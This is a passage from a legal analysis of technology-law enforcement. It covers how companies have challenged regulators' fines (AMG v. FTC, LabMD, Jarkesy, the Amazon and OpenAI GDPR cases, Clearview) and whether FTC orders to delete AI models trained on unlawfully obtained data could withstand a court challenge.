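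HIPAA's first criminal case ended in a quick conviction but did not settle who could be directly liable under the law. Richard Gibson, who worked at a Seattle cancer clinic, used a patient's name, birth date and social security number to get credit cards. He pleaded guilty on 19 August 2004, and Kaufman & Canoles' *First Criminal Case Conviction Under HIPAA* describes this as the first conviction under the privacy rule. But the rule binds hospitals, insurers and similar organisations, and Crowell & Moring's *First Ever HIPAA Privacy Criminal Conviction* notes that Gibson was apparently just an employee of one. Ten months later, Stevens reports, the Justice Department's own legal advisers concluded that only those organisations and, depending on the facts, some of their officers and employees were directly liable for the crime. Other people might still be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding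 the offence. This conclusion cast doubt on Gibson's conviction, and no judge had examined the question because he had pleaded guilty.

One ruling may not settle how a law applies. A January 2019 ruling established who can sue under BIPA, but an appeals court first decided how the 2024 cap on damages affects older claims in April 2026, 11 years after the first suit.

### How much can nine laws support?

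The median wait for a first action under these laws is 11 months. The mean is 43 months, mostly because of Texas, and 18 months without it.

Even if these nine laws were a random sample of all technology laws, the median wait would be very uncertain. Each law would have an even chance of falling above or below the true median, so the chance of eight or more falling on the same side would be 20 in 512, or about 4%. The range from the second-shortest wait to the second-longest, 2 to 78 months, would therefore have about a 96% chance of containing the true median.

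These laws are not a random sample, however. They are well known largely because someone enforced them, so the table leaves out laws that nobody has ever used, which have the longest waits. A list made in 2021 would have shown no first action for Texas, even after twenty years. Typical waits are therefore probably longer than the table suggests.

The causes are even harder to separate. Six possible causes, each present or absent, give 64 combinations, and nine laws can cover at most nine of them. Some laws also combine several causes. HIPAA, for example, had low penalties, a cure period and a lenient agency, all of which would be expected to delay a first case. The table can rule out simple explanations, such as that private plaintiffs are always faster or that enough complaints will produce a fine, but it can't be used to estimate how many months a cure period adds. The comparisons between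 pairs are stronger evidence, though each rests on one pair. The firmest conclusion they support is that the same duties, in nearly the same words, can go almost fourteen years longer without a first case in one state than in another.

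## Which arguments have defeated or reduced regulators' penalties?

Google's objections to its €50 million fine in France all failed, but other penalties have been reduced or overturned. The successful arguments mostly concerned the regulator's powers or procedure, not whether the company had broken the law. If a court finds that a regulator never had a power, the regulator can't use it against anyone until legislators grant it. A procedural mistake usually invalidates only one decision, and the regulator may be able to correct the mistake and decide again. A successful argument that a fine is disproportionate reduces the fine but leaves the finding of a violation in place.

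### Refunds the law never mentioned

The FTC suffered its costliest loss in April 2021. A lower court had ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans on misleading terms, to pay $1.27 billion, mainly for refunds to borrowers. The FTC had sought the money under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask for a "permanent injunction", a court order to stop a practice. Federal appeals courts had accepted for decades that a judge who could issue the injunction could also order refunds, until the Seventh Circuit rejected that view in 2019.

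In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, all nine Supreme Court justices rejected the FTC's view that Section 13(b) let it obtain refunds. The section mentions only injunctions, and it applies when someone "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, whereas refunds address past violations. Congress had also provided for refunds separately in Section 19, which requires the FTC either to show that the company broke an FTC rule, or to win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The justices doubted that Congress would have set those conditions while letting the FTC avoid them by using Section 13(b).

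Better reasoning could not have helped the FTC here, because the statute did not give it the power it had claimed. The House of Representatives passed a bill to restore that power in July 2021, but the Senate did not. The FTC used its other powers instead. That October it sent hundreds of companies notice of its earlier litigated orders, so that it could seek penalties based on those orders. It also wrote new rules, including one in 2024 against fake reviews, because it can seek penalties and refunds when a company breaks a rule.

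COPPA cases were largely unaffected because they enforce an FTC rule. Where no rule covers a new technology, the FTC's first case may now end with an order to stop but no money for the people affected.

### Unclear laws and unclear orders

Companies accused of breaking a broad law often argue that they had no fair warning of what it required. The hotel group Wyndham made this argument after the FTC sued it in 2012. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen the card details of more than 619,000 customers. No rule set security standards for hotels, so the FTC sued under its general power over unfair practices.

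The Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, let the FTC's case against Wyndham go ahead in August 2015. It agreed that companies are entitled to fair notice but set a low standard for it. If the judges had been deferring to the FTC's interpretation of the statute, Wyndham might have been entitled to know that interpretation with near certainty. But they were interpreting the statute themselves, so it was enough that Wyndham could have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. According to the FTC, Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and left default passwords in place. It was also hacked three times, and the first two attacks had given it warning before the third.

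Wyndham settled that December without paying anything, but accepted 20 years of obligations, including yearly security assessments. The fair-warning argument would be stronger for a company that had chosen between two sensible readings of a new duty, since Wyndham's conduct looked careless on any reading.

Companies have had more success challenging vague orders than vague laws. LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, exposed a file on about 9,300 patients because someone had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer. The FTC ordered it to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal data. In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama, threw the order out as too vague.

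LabMD won even though the judges assumed that its poor security was unfair. They objected that the FTC's order was too vague to enforce. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying it, the FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable security programme needs a certain safeguard, LabMD's expert would disagree, and nothing in the order would help a judge choose between them. Since a company can face penalties for disobeying an order, the order has to specify what the company must do or stop doing.

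The FTC had used similar wording in consent orders for more than fifteen years before an appeals court rejected it as too imprecise in LabMD's case. The ruling left the FTC's authority over data security intact, and from 2019 the agency wrote longer orders that listed specific safeguards and required senior managers to certify compliance every year. LabMD's win therefore led to clearer but more numerous requirements for later companies. An order to delete an AI model would have to be just as precise.

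### Who has to convince a jury?

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cannot impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own hearings, because defendants have a right to a jury. The Constitution's Seventh Amendment preserves that right in lawsuits of the kind that English common-law courts once heard. The Court reasoned that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud, and that civil penalties are meant to punish, and punishment was historically a matter for the common-law courts. The SEC can still seek the same penalties by suing in federal court.

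Justice Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the decision cast doubt on more than 200 statutes. Phone companies soon used it to challenge fines from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 2024 the FCC had fined T-Mobile roughly $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million. The carriers had given "aggregators" access to customers' locations, which the aggregators resold, and news reports in 2018 had revealed abuses. The Fifth Circuit accepted the jury argument and threw out AT&T's fine, but two other appeals courts upheld the other three fines.

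On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the difference from *Jarkesy* is what happens when a company refuses to pay. The SEC could collect by garnishing wages, but the FCC cannot collect the fine itself. The Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the case anew to a jury, with no weight given to the FCC's findings. No interest builds up in the meantime, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings.

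The carriers had paid and then appealed, which meant giving up a jury and facing judges who defer to the FCC on the facts. They argued that refusing to pay was unrealistic, because no carrier wants to defy its main regulator and wait for a trial that may never come. Chief Justice Roberts replied that criminal defendants face similarly hard choices when deciding whether to plead guilty. Justice Thomas, the lone dissenter, agreed about the Seventh Amendment but would have refunded the carriers because they had paid believing they had to.

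The FCC kept its procedure for issuing fines but lost some of its leverage. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reported that carriers do not have to pay right away, and the Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may refuse to pay and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues. The Justice Department would then decide which of the FCC's cases are worth pursuing. At least eleven other federal statutes set up similar procedures, according to a brief in the case.

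A US agency can therefore still announce a penalty by itself if the company can get a jury trial before it has to pay. This argument never applied to the FTC's COPPA cases, because the FTC must go to court for civil penalties. HHS's fines for breaches of medical privacy look more vulnerable, since HHS imposes them after an in-house hearing. A court might still uphold them under the "public rights" exception, which covers fields such as tax, immigration and public benefits.

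### Does a company have to be at fault?

European regulators can impose binding fines themselves, so the companies they fine have used different arguments. In October 2019 the Berlin data protection authority fined the landlord Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' records that it no longer needed. The Berlin Regional Court ended the case in 2021. It reasoned that under German law an authority can fine a company only for an offence by one of its managers, and that the authority had not identified such an offence.

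The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument on 5 December 2023. The GDPR imposes duties directly on companies, and a member state cannot add a condition that would make fines harder to impose. The court also confirmed that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole corporate group, settling a question that Google's French case had left open. It ruled in companies' favour that an authority can fine them only for an intentional or negligent breach, but this standard is easy to meet. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it actually knew, and even if its managers were not involved. An appeal court in Berlin then sent the case back to the Regional Court.

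Amazon benefited from this ruling more than Deutsche Wohnen did. In July 2021, Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million, then the largest GDPR fine, over targeted advertising. The case began with a complaint from the French group La Quadrature du Net. According to PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746M GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator*, Amazon appealed that October and lost completely in the lower court in March 2025. The higher court, the Administrative Court, annulled the fine on 12 March 2026.

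According to CNPD (2026), the court overturned Amazon's fine only because the CNPD had not assessed whether Amazon was negligent, a requirement that became clear more than two years after the CNPD's decision. The court agreed with the CNPD that Amazon could not justify its advertising by its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not need users' consent, and that it had not informed users properly. The order to comply, backed by a penalty of €746,000 a day, no longer had any purpose because Amazon had already changed its practices.

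Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) reported that the regulator, the CNPD, must reassess the case. The CNPD says it is still handling the case, so a new fine is possible. Amazon's best defence would be that the law on advertising and legitimate interests was unsettled when it acted, since the Court of Justice did not rule firmly on it until a July 2023 case about Meta. That defence is less convincing for the failures to inform users, where the GDPR's text is more specific. Amazon has lost the argument over how it handled people's data, but it has kept its money for nearly five years.

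### How large may the fine be?

The phone company 1&1 won one of the steepest court reductions of a fine. Its call centre gave customer information to anyone who supplied the customer's name and date of birth, which let a woman's former partner get her new phone number. Germany's federal data protection commissioner fined the company €9.55 million in December 2019. In November 2020 the Bonn Regional Court agreed that the checks were inadequate but cut the fine by 91%, to €900,000. The court considered the company's fault slight, because the company had used the same checks for years without objection, and callers could not have obtained data on a massive scale.

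The Bonn judges also criticised the German authorities' method of calculating fines, which started from turnover. Under that method, a large company would pay a large fine for a small breach. The authorities later switched to EU-wide guidelines, adopted in 2023, that give more weight to how serious the breach was.

In Britain the largest cuts came before any court was involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells a company what fine it intends to impose, and the company can reply. In July 2019 the ICO proposed to fine British Airways £183.4 million and the hotel group Marriott £99.2 million over data breaches. The final fines in October 2020 were £20 million and £18.4 million, cuts of 89% and 81%.

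The pandemic devastated both businesses but explains little of the difference. Most of the reduction came when the ICO lowered the starting point to £30 million for British Airways and £28 million for Marriott. It then cut each figure by 20% for steps the companies had taken, such as cooperating and limiting the damage, and took off another £4 million for Covid-19. British Airways had objected to an unpublished internal document that tied fines to turnover, and the ICO stopped relying on it. The ICO published new guidance on fines in 2024.

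Neither company admitted liability, and no judge ruled on the arguments. The penalty proposed in a notice of intent is therefore a weak predictor of what a company will pay.

American courts can also object to the size of a fine. In January 2021 the Fifth Circuit threw out a $4.3 million fine against M.D. Anderson, a Texas cancer centre that had lost an unencrypted laptop and two USB drives with data on about 35,000 people. HHS had not fined other organisations for similar losses, and the judges found no good explanation for the difference. HHS had also misread the yearly caps on its penalties, and admitted during the appeal that it could defend no more than $450,000. The court went further and annulled the whole fine, partly because the rule requires a "mechanism" for encryption and the centre had one, even if staff did not always use it.

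### OpenAI and the wrong regulator

Google lost its jurisdiction argument in France because its Irish subsidiary did not yet control European users' data when Google was fined. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary was in place early enough for the same argument in Italy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened penalty proceedings on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in Ireland as its establishment in the EU.

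The Garante continued, and on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It accused the company of failing to notify it of the breach, training its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data, and having no system to check users' ages, among other things. OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine while OpenAI appealed, on condition that the company supply a guarantee for the full amount, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine*.

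On 18 March 2026, the Rome court annulled the Garante's entire decision against OpenAI on the first of the company's ten grounds, without considering the other nine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Judge Damiana Colla held that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but should have handed it to the Irish regulator as soon as OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. She relied on the European Data Protection Board's 2019 opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists.

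The Garante had sent Ireland the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished before February 2024. It pointed out that the Board had described its opinion as "mainly" about continuing violations. Colla took "mainly" to show that the opinion covered finished ones too. She also thought the Garante's approach was unworkable, because a court would have to examine the violations to find out which authority could examine them. Other national authorities had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

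*Establish, Then Escape?* argues that Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, so it may not cover conduct that ended before that establishment existed. If so, no authority can act on what OpenAI did at ChatGPT's launch. The paper applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. DeepSeek could defeat every pending case by opening a recognised office just before the first fine.

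This worry assumes that Ireland would be unable to act, which no court has decided. Under the Board's opinion, the case continues before the new lead authority, and the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). But the critics have a good point about incentives, because even if Ireland can act, a company gains time by moving its case there, and the complaints against Facebook showed that this can mean years. The critics suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

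The judgment could still be appealed in Italy, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the decision's removal from the regulator's website as temporary. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) treats the case as the only final GDPR action on generative AI so far, although the Garante also fined the maker of the Replika chatbot €5 million in 2025.

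The Garante has continued to pursue AI companies. In July 2026 it fined the American operator of Character.AI, a virtual-character chat service, €158,000 for failings that included poor privacy information and weak protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The company had also been late in appointing an EU representative, which only companies without an EU establishment must do. Its lack of an establishment probably protected the Garante's power to fine it. The Garante's press release *Facebook* announces a far larger fine of €805 million on Meta. Meta's lead authority under the GDPR is Ireland's regulator, so Meta has an obvious reason to raise OpenAI's argument.

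### Penalties that came too late

Italian courts have also annulled fines because the Garante took too long. In 2024 the Rome court annulled a €26.5 million fine on the energy company Enel, holding that the Garante had missed its 120-day deadline for notifying a company of alleged violations. But GALA's *Enel vs Garante case* reports that the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, overturned that ruling.

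The Rome court found a sanction against the state broadcaster RAI invalid because the Garante had exceeded the twelve months it had to conclude the case. The sanction followed a politician's complaint about one of RAI's programmes. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Siri case report privacy guarantor sanction out of time* (2026) reports that the Court of Cassation rejected appeals by both the politician and the Garante.

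Three later rulings by the same court are hard to reconcile with RAI's win. According to imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026), the Garante can still impose a penalty after missing the time limit for answering a complaint, which is nine months, or up to twelve with an extension. The 120 days begin only when the Garante has definitively established a violation, not when it first hears of one. Until then it must avoid unjustified delay, and a judge can review whether it did. Once it has notified the company, its only remaining deadline is the general limit of five years from the violation. The missed-deadline argument is therefore much weaker in Italy, though a very slow investigation could still be challenged.

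### Clearview's two ways out

Clearview AI collects photos of faces from the internet and sells police forces and security agencies a tool for searching them. In May 2022 the ICO fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data. Clearview, a US company, argued that British law did not apply to it. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal agreed, because Clearview served only law enforcement and security agencies outside the UK and EU, and their contractors, according to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025). The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, and the UK's version keeps that exclusion. The tribunal ruled that the exclusion covered Clearview's work for foreign governments.

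The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision in October 2025. Its summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), interprets the exclusion narrowly. The exclusion covers activities over which EU member states kept control, and a private company does not qualify merely because its customers are foreign governments. The law can also apply to foreign companies if their work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The judges held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for later use can count as monitoring even if no human is watching, and that a company is also covered if its work relates to monitoring by its customers.

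The ruling restored the ICO's power but did not decide whether the fine was justified, a question the Upper Tribunal sent back to the First-tier Tribunal. In December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to take the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). By March 2026, almost four years after the fine, no tribunal had ruled on whether it was justified, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026).

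Clearview has avoided its other European fines without needing an argument against them. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it a total of about €100 million. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) found in April 2025 that it had paid nothing. The company has no offices or assets in the EU to seize, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect European regulatory fines. Clearview has also ignored the GDPR's requirement to appoint an EU representative. Greece tried to deliver its €20 million penalty through its consulate in New York, but nobody came to receive the document. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had imposed the maximum fine to "name and shame" and did not expect payment.

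Clearview also argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no customers or place of business in the EU. It has said it cannot delete French residents' pictures because a photo does not show someone's nationality or where they live. That suggests it cannot avoid collecting Europeans' faces either.

Regulators have therefore turned to people they can reach. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they risk penalties if they use Clearview, and began investigating whether its directors are personally liable. The French authority reportedly sought help from the FTC. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, which could in principle lead to prison sentences, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Managers who travel to Europe might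 take that more seriously than a fine. Illinois residents did not have the problem of reaching Clearview from abroad, because they could sue it in an American court.

Most large technology companies do have European assets, so an appeal can delay their payment for a long time but does not prevent it. In September 2025 noyb calculated that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large technology companies, with billions still under appeal.

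### Arguments and results

The table first lists arguments that removed a regulator's power, then those that annulled a single decision, then those that only reduced the penalty. Arguments that failed or are unresolved come last.

| Argument | Case | Result | What the regulator did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law gives no power to order refunds | AMG v. FTC, 2021 | Power lost in all cases under Section 13(b) | FTC relied on rules and penalty notices |
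| Right to a jury, binding penalty | SEC v. Jarkesy, 2024 | Power to impose fraud penalties in-house lost | SEC must sue in court |
| Order too vague | LabMD v. FTC, 2018 | Order annulled; power over data security kept | FTC wrote more specific orders |
| No assessment of fault | Amazon v. CNPD, 2026 | €746 million fine annulled; breaches upheld | CNPD is continuing the case |
| Wrong country's regulator | OpenAI v. Garante, 2026 | €15 million fine and media campaign annulled | Garante removed the decision from its site and fined Character.AI's operator |
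| Inconsistent and above the legal cap | M.D. Anderson v. HHS, 2021 | $4.3 million fine annulled | HHS had already lowered its yearly caps in 2019 |
| Missed deadline | RAI v. Garante, 2026 | Sanction annulled | Garante won later rulings on deadlines |
| Fine out of proportion | 1&1, 2020 | €9.55 million cut to €900,000 | German authorities moved to EU guidelines |
| Fine out of proportion | British Airways, 2020 | £183.4 million proposed, £20 million imposed | ICO published new fining guidance in 2024 |
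| Fine out of proportion | Marriott, 2020 | £99.2 million proposed, £18.4 million imposed | Same |
| No fair warning | FTC v. Wyndham, 2015 | Failed | FTC settled without a payment |
| Right to a jury, penalty not binding | FCC v. AT&T, 2026 | Failed | FCC can keep its procedure, but needs a jury trial to force payment |
| No guilty manager identified | Deutsche Wohnen, 2023 | Failed, but authorities must show fault | Case returned to the Berlin court |
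| Outside the reach of UK law | Clearview v. ICO | Succeeded in 2023, reversed in 2025 | ICO faces a further appeal |

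## Have orders to delete AI models been tested in court?

Apparently no court has examined a contested order to delete an AI model, though courts have examined refunds, fines and security orders. Model deletion means destroying a model or algorithm built from unlawfully obtained data, along with the data. Lawyers also call it algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making wrongdoers give up their profits. The FTC first ordered it in 2019. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), the law scholar Christina Lee counted at least nine more FTC settlements that used it.

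### Why delete the model too?

When the FTC made website operators delete children's details in 2001, the operators lost most of what they had gained by collecting them. Deleting data achieves much less once a company has trained a model on it, because the model works without the data. FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter argued in 2021 that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm developed with it. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that an FTC official called model deletion a "significant part" of how the agency enforces the law on AI.

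The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that removing only the unlawful data from a trained model is often so difficult that the company may have to destroy the whole model. Training makes many small changes to a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each photo affects many parameters that other photos also affect, so there is no single entry to erase.

The surest method is to train the model again without the data. Engineers can reduce the amount of retraining by splitting the training data into, say, 20 parts, training a small model on each part and combining the models' answers. If one person withdraws consent, the engineers retrain only one of the 20 models. This helps much less when a company has collected many people's data unlawfully. If the records are spread at random, deleting 10 of them would mean retraining about 40% of the models on average, and deleting 100 would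 mean retraining more than 99%.

Another approach adjusts the finished model until it no longer seems to contain the information. This costs less but is difficult to verify, since researchers have sometimes recovered supposedly removed information with a little extra training. Deleting the whole model avoids that problem. The company can still train a replacement on lawful data, but it has to pay for the retraining and accept the delay and any loss of quality. Retraining may be fairly inexpensive for a small face recognition model, but it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models behind chatbots.

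### From Cambridge Analytica to Rite Aid

The FTC's four best-known orders had different legal grounds, and the later ones reached further.

| Company | Legal basis | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deception, under the FTC Act | All data from its Facebook app, and any work product, including algorithms or equations, that came even partly from that data, within 10 days of the order taking effect |
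| Everalbum, 2021 | Deception, under the FTC Act | Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, within 30 days; face measurements of users who had not consented, and any model or algorithm developed even partly with app users' biometric data, within 90 days |
| WW International and Kurbo, 2022 | COPPA | Children's data held without notice to parents and their consent, and any model or algorithm developed even partly with data collected from children |
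| Rite Aid, 2023 | Unfair practices under the FTC Act, and breach of a 2010 order | Customer photos and videos used or collected for face recognition, and any data, models or algorithms derived even partly from them, within 45 days |

Cambridge Analytica profiled voters for political campaigns. It worked with an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, whose Facebook app paid people a few dollars to answer a survey and share their profile data. Half of them refused at first, so the app promised not to download anything that identified them. Commissioner Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, found that the app still collected the Facebook IDs of at least 250,000 users, along with data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan used the survey answers to train an algorithm that predicted personality from Facebook "likes" alone, so he could also score friends who hadn't taken the survey.

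Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt when the FTC filed its complaint in July 2019, and it never replied. The commissioners therefore took the allegations as true and issued the FTC's *Final Order* that November. They also found that other people or firms still held the data or models based on it. This shows a weakness of the remedy, because deleting one copy leaves the others in place.

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that grouped pictures by the faces in them, and used the photos to develop its own face recognition technology. According to the FTC, its website implied that face recognition was off unless a user turned it on. But it was on by default, and until April 2019 only users in Texas, Illinois, Washington State and the EU could turn it off. Lee suggests the company made this exception because those places had stricter rules on biometric data.

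The World Privacy Forum reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the deletion order "an important course correction" because earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms built on ill-gotten data. The law firm Perkins Coie pointed out that the FTC's complaint suggested Everalbum had built its technology with improperly obtained photos but made no legal claim about this. The order therefore went beyond the charge, but Everalbum accepted it and, in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, gave up its right to challenge the order in court.

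Kurbo was a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, owned by WW International (formerly Weight Watchers). Until late 2019, a child could open an account by claiming to be over 13. The FTC alleged that hundreds of users who did this later changed their birth dates to show they were younger and kept their access. In a settlement, the companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and any algorithms built from it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* notes that this went further than earlier COPPA remedies by stopping companies from benefiting later from the data. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) objected that the FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithm on the data, or identified any model to delete.

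The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores and online for five years.

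In Rite Aid's case, unlike the others, the FTC objected to how the company used the system and did not claim that it had collected the photos illegally. Lee points out that the order covered models derived from the photos, which may not include the model that made the false matches, since Rite Aid got its technology from two outside suppliers. The FTC's *Decision and Order* also required Rite Aid to tell everyone who had received the images, except government bodies, to delete them and anything derived from them. Those recipients were not parties to the settlement, and it is unclear what would happen if they refused.

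### Why has nobody fought one?

Judges approved the Kurbo and Rite Aid orders, but only as settlements. Rite Aid also consented to a matching change to its 2010 order, and the FTC (2024) issued the change that March. No judge reviewed the Cambridge Analytica or Everalbum orders.

None of the four companies had much reason to defend a model. Cambridge Analytica had closed. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy proceedings and, according to the FTC's complaint, had stopped using face recognition in 2020. Kurbo may never have had a model. Everalbum, later renamed Paravision, said it had already deleted its data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. These four cases are therefore little guide to how a company would respond if the model were its main product, because it would have far more at stake.

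### What could a defendant argue?

A company contesting a deletion order could start by challenging the FTC's power to issue it. The FTC Act lets the agency order a company to "cease and desist" from an unlawful practice but does not mention algorithms. In its Cambridge Analytica opinion, the FTC relied on Supreme Court decisions that let it write orders broad enough to prevent similar violations, but it did not explain why this covers destroying something that already exists. The company could also compare deletion with the refunds in *AMG*, which the Supreme Court refused because they dealt with past conduct.

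The natural reply is that a company profits again from the original deception each time it uses the model, so the order stops something that is still happening. *AMG* also concerned only the FTC's power to seek injunctions in federal court, not the orders it issues itself. In COPPA cases the FTC has another basis for deletion, because a court can order whatever relief is necessary to redress consumers' injuries when a company breaks an FTC rule. The argument that the FTC lacks the power to obtain deletion therefore looks strongest when it sues in court over conduct that no rule covers.

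Older case law gives companies a better argument that deleting a model is disproportionate. In *Jacob Siegel* (1946), the FTC ordered a clothing company to give up the name "Alpacuna" because it suggested that the coats contained vicuña wool. The Supreme Court said that judges should normally accept the FTC's choice of remedy if it has a reasonable relation to the violation. But it sent the case back, because a trade name is a valuable asset and the FTC had not properly considered whether something less drastic would be enough. A company ordered to delete a model worth far more than that name could make the same argument, especially if only a small part of the training data was unlawful.

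*Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) argues that deleting models would often be disproportionate and contrary to law, and gives the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI as an example. Lee adds that a company might still have built a model without the unlawful data, perhaps a slightly worse one, so destroying the whole model can take away more than the company gained from that data. Deletion can also hurt other businesses that rely on the model while doing little harm to the company that broke the law. Lee recommends that enforcers match the remedy to the harm and consider everyone the order would affect.

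These objections are persuasive for a huge model with a little unlawful data in its training set, but less so for Everalbum, whose technology depended on its users' photos. Excusing small amounts of unlawful data would also let a company reduce its risk by mixing that data into a larger collection, and the company would be safer the harder the data was to remove.

A company arguing that a deletion order is too vague would rely on *LabMD*, where an appeals court rejected an order to maintain "reasonable" security. Deletion orders are more precise, with deadlines and defined terms. The Ever order clearly covers a model trained directly on users' photos, but it is less clear whether "in whole or in part" covers a new model trained on the old one's output. The Kurbo order applied to any "algorithm" developed with children's data, which could conceivably include a simple spreadsheet formula.

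Finally, a company could claim that its model is speech. Some US appeals courts have treated computer source code as speech, but the law is unsettled on whether the same applies to a model's parameters. The FTC would answer that it is punishing unlawful data collection, regardless of what the model expresses. Clearview AI made a related argument in Illinois, that the First Amendment protected its collection of faceprints. In August 2021 a Cook County judge accepted that the activity had some protection but found that BIPA's consent rules were a justified limit on it. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether a court could order deletion.

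### Clearview's settlements in Illinois

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which brought that suit with several other groups, had asked the court to make Clearview delete faceprints taken from Illinois residents without consent. The May 2022 settlement instead limited who could use Clearview's database. The company agreed never to give access to most private companies and individuals in the United States, and to deny Illinois state and local bodies, including the police, access for five years. It also had to let Illinois residents block searches for their faces, and to spend $50,000 advertising that option.

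Clearview could still sell to federal agencies and to police in other states, and its lawyers said the agreement would hardly change its business. The ban on sales to Illinois police ends in 2027, but the nationwide ban is permanent and limits Clearview's future business much more than a fine would have.

In a separate class action, Clearview had little money to pay a settlement, so it agreed to give the class a 23% stake, worth about $52 million at the company's January 2024 valuation of $225 million. Class members receive money if Clearview is sold, goes public or closes down with assets left. Their representative can also sell the stake, or choose before the end of September 2027 to take 17% of the revenue Clearview has earned since the settlement's final approval.

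Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected that the stake's value was too uncertain and that the deal did nothing to stop Clearview's conduct. It is also odd to compensate people for having their faces scanned by making them better off if Clearview sells more searches. The response to these objections was that Clearview probably could not have paid a large judgment, or perhaps even the cost of a trial. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025, and what the class receives depends on how well the company does.

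The stake lets victims share in the value of the unlawful data, whereas model deletion destroys that value for both them and the company. Victims may get some money, but Clearview keeps its database.

### A step back by the FTC

The FTC has recently been less inclined to require deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given the AI company Clarifai about three million user photos and demographic data in 2014 to train face recognition. Some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai at the time. The settlement prohibited further misrepresentations about privacy but required no payment or deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that, on the day of the announcement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained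 available. It also notes that the FTC's Disney settlement did not require deletion.

Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, and nine days later told the office of Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai had obtained the photos more than eleven years earlier, so the models were probably worth little by then.

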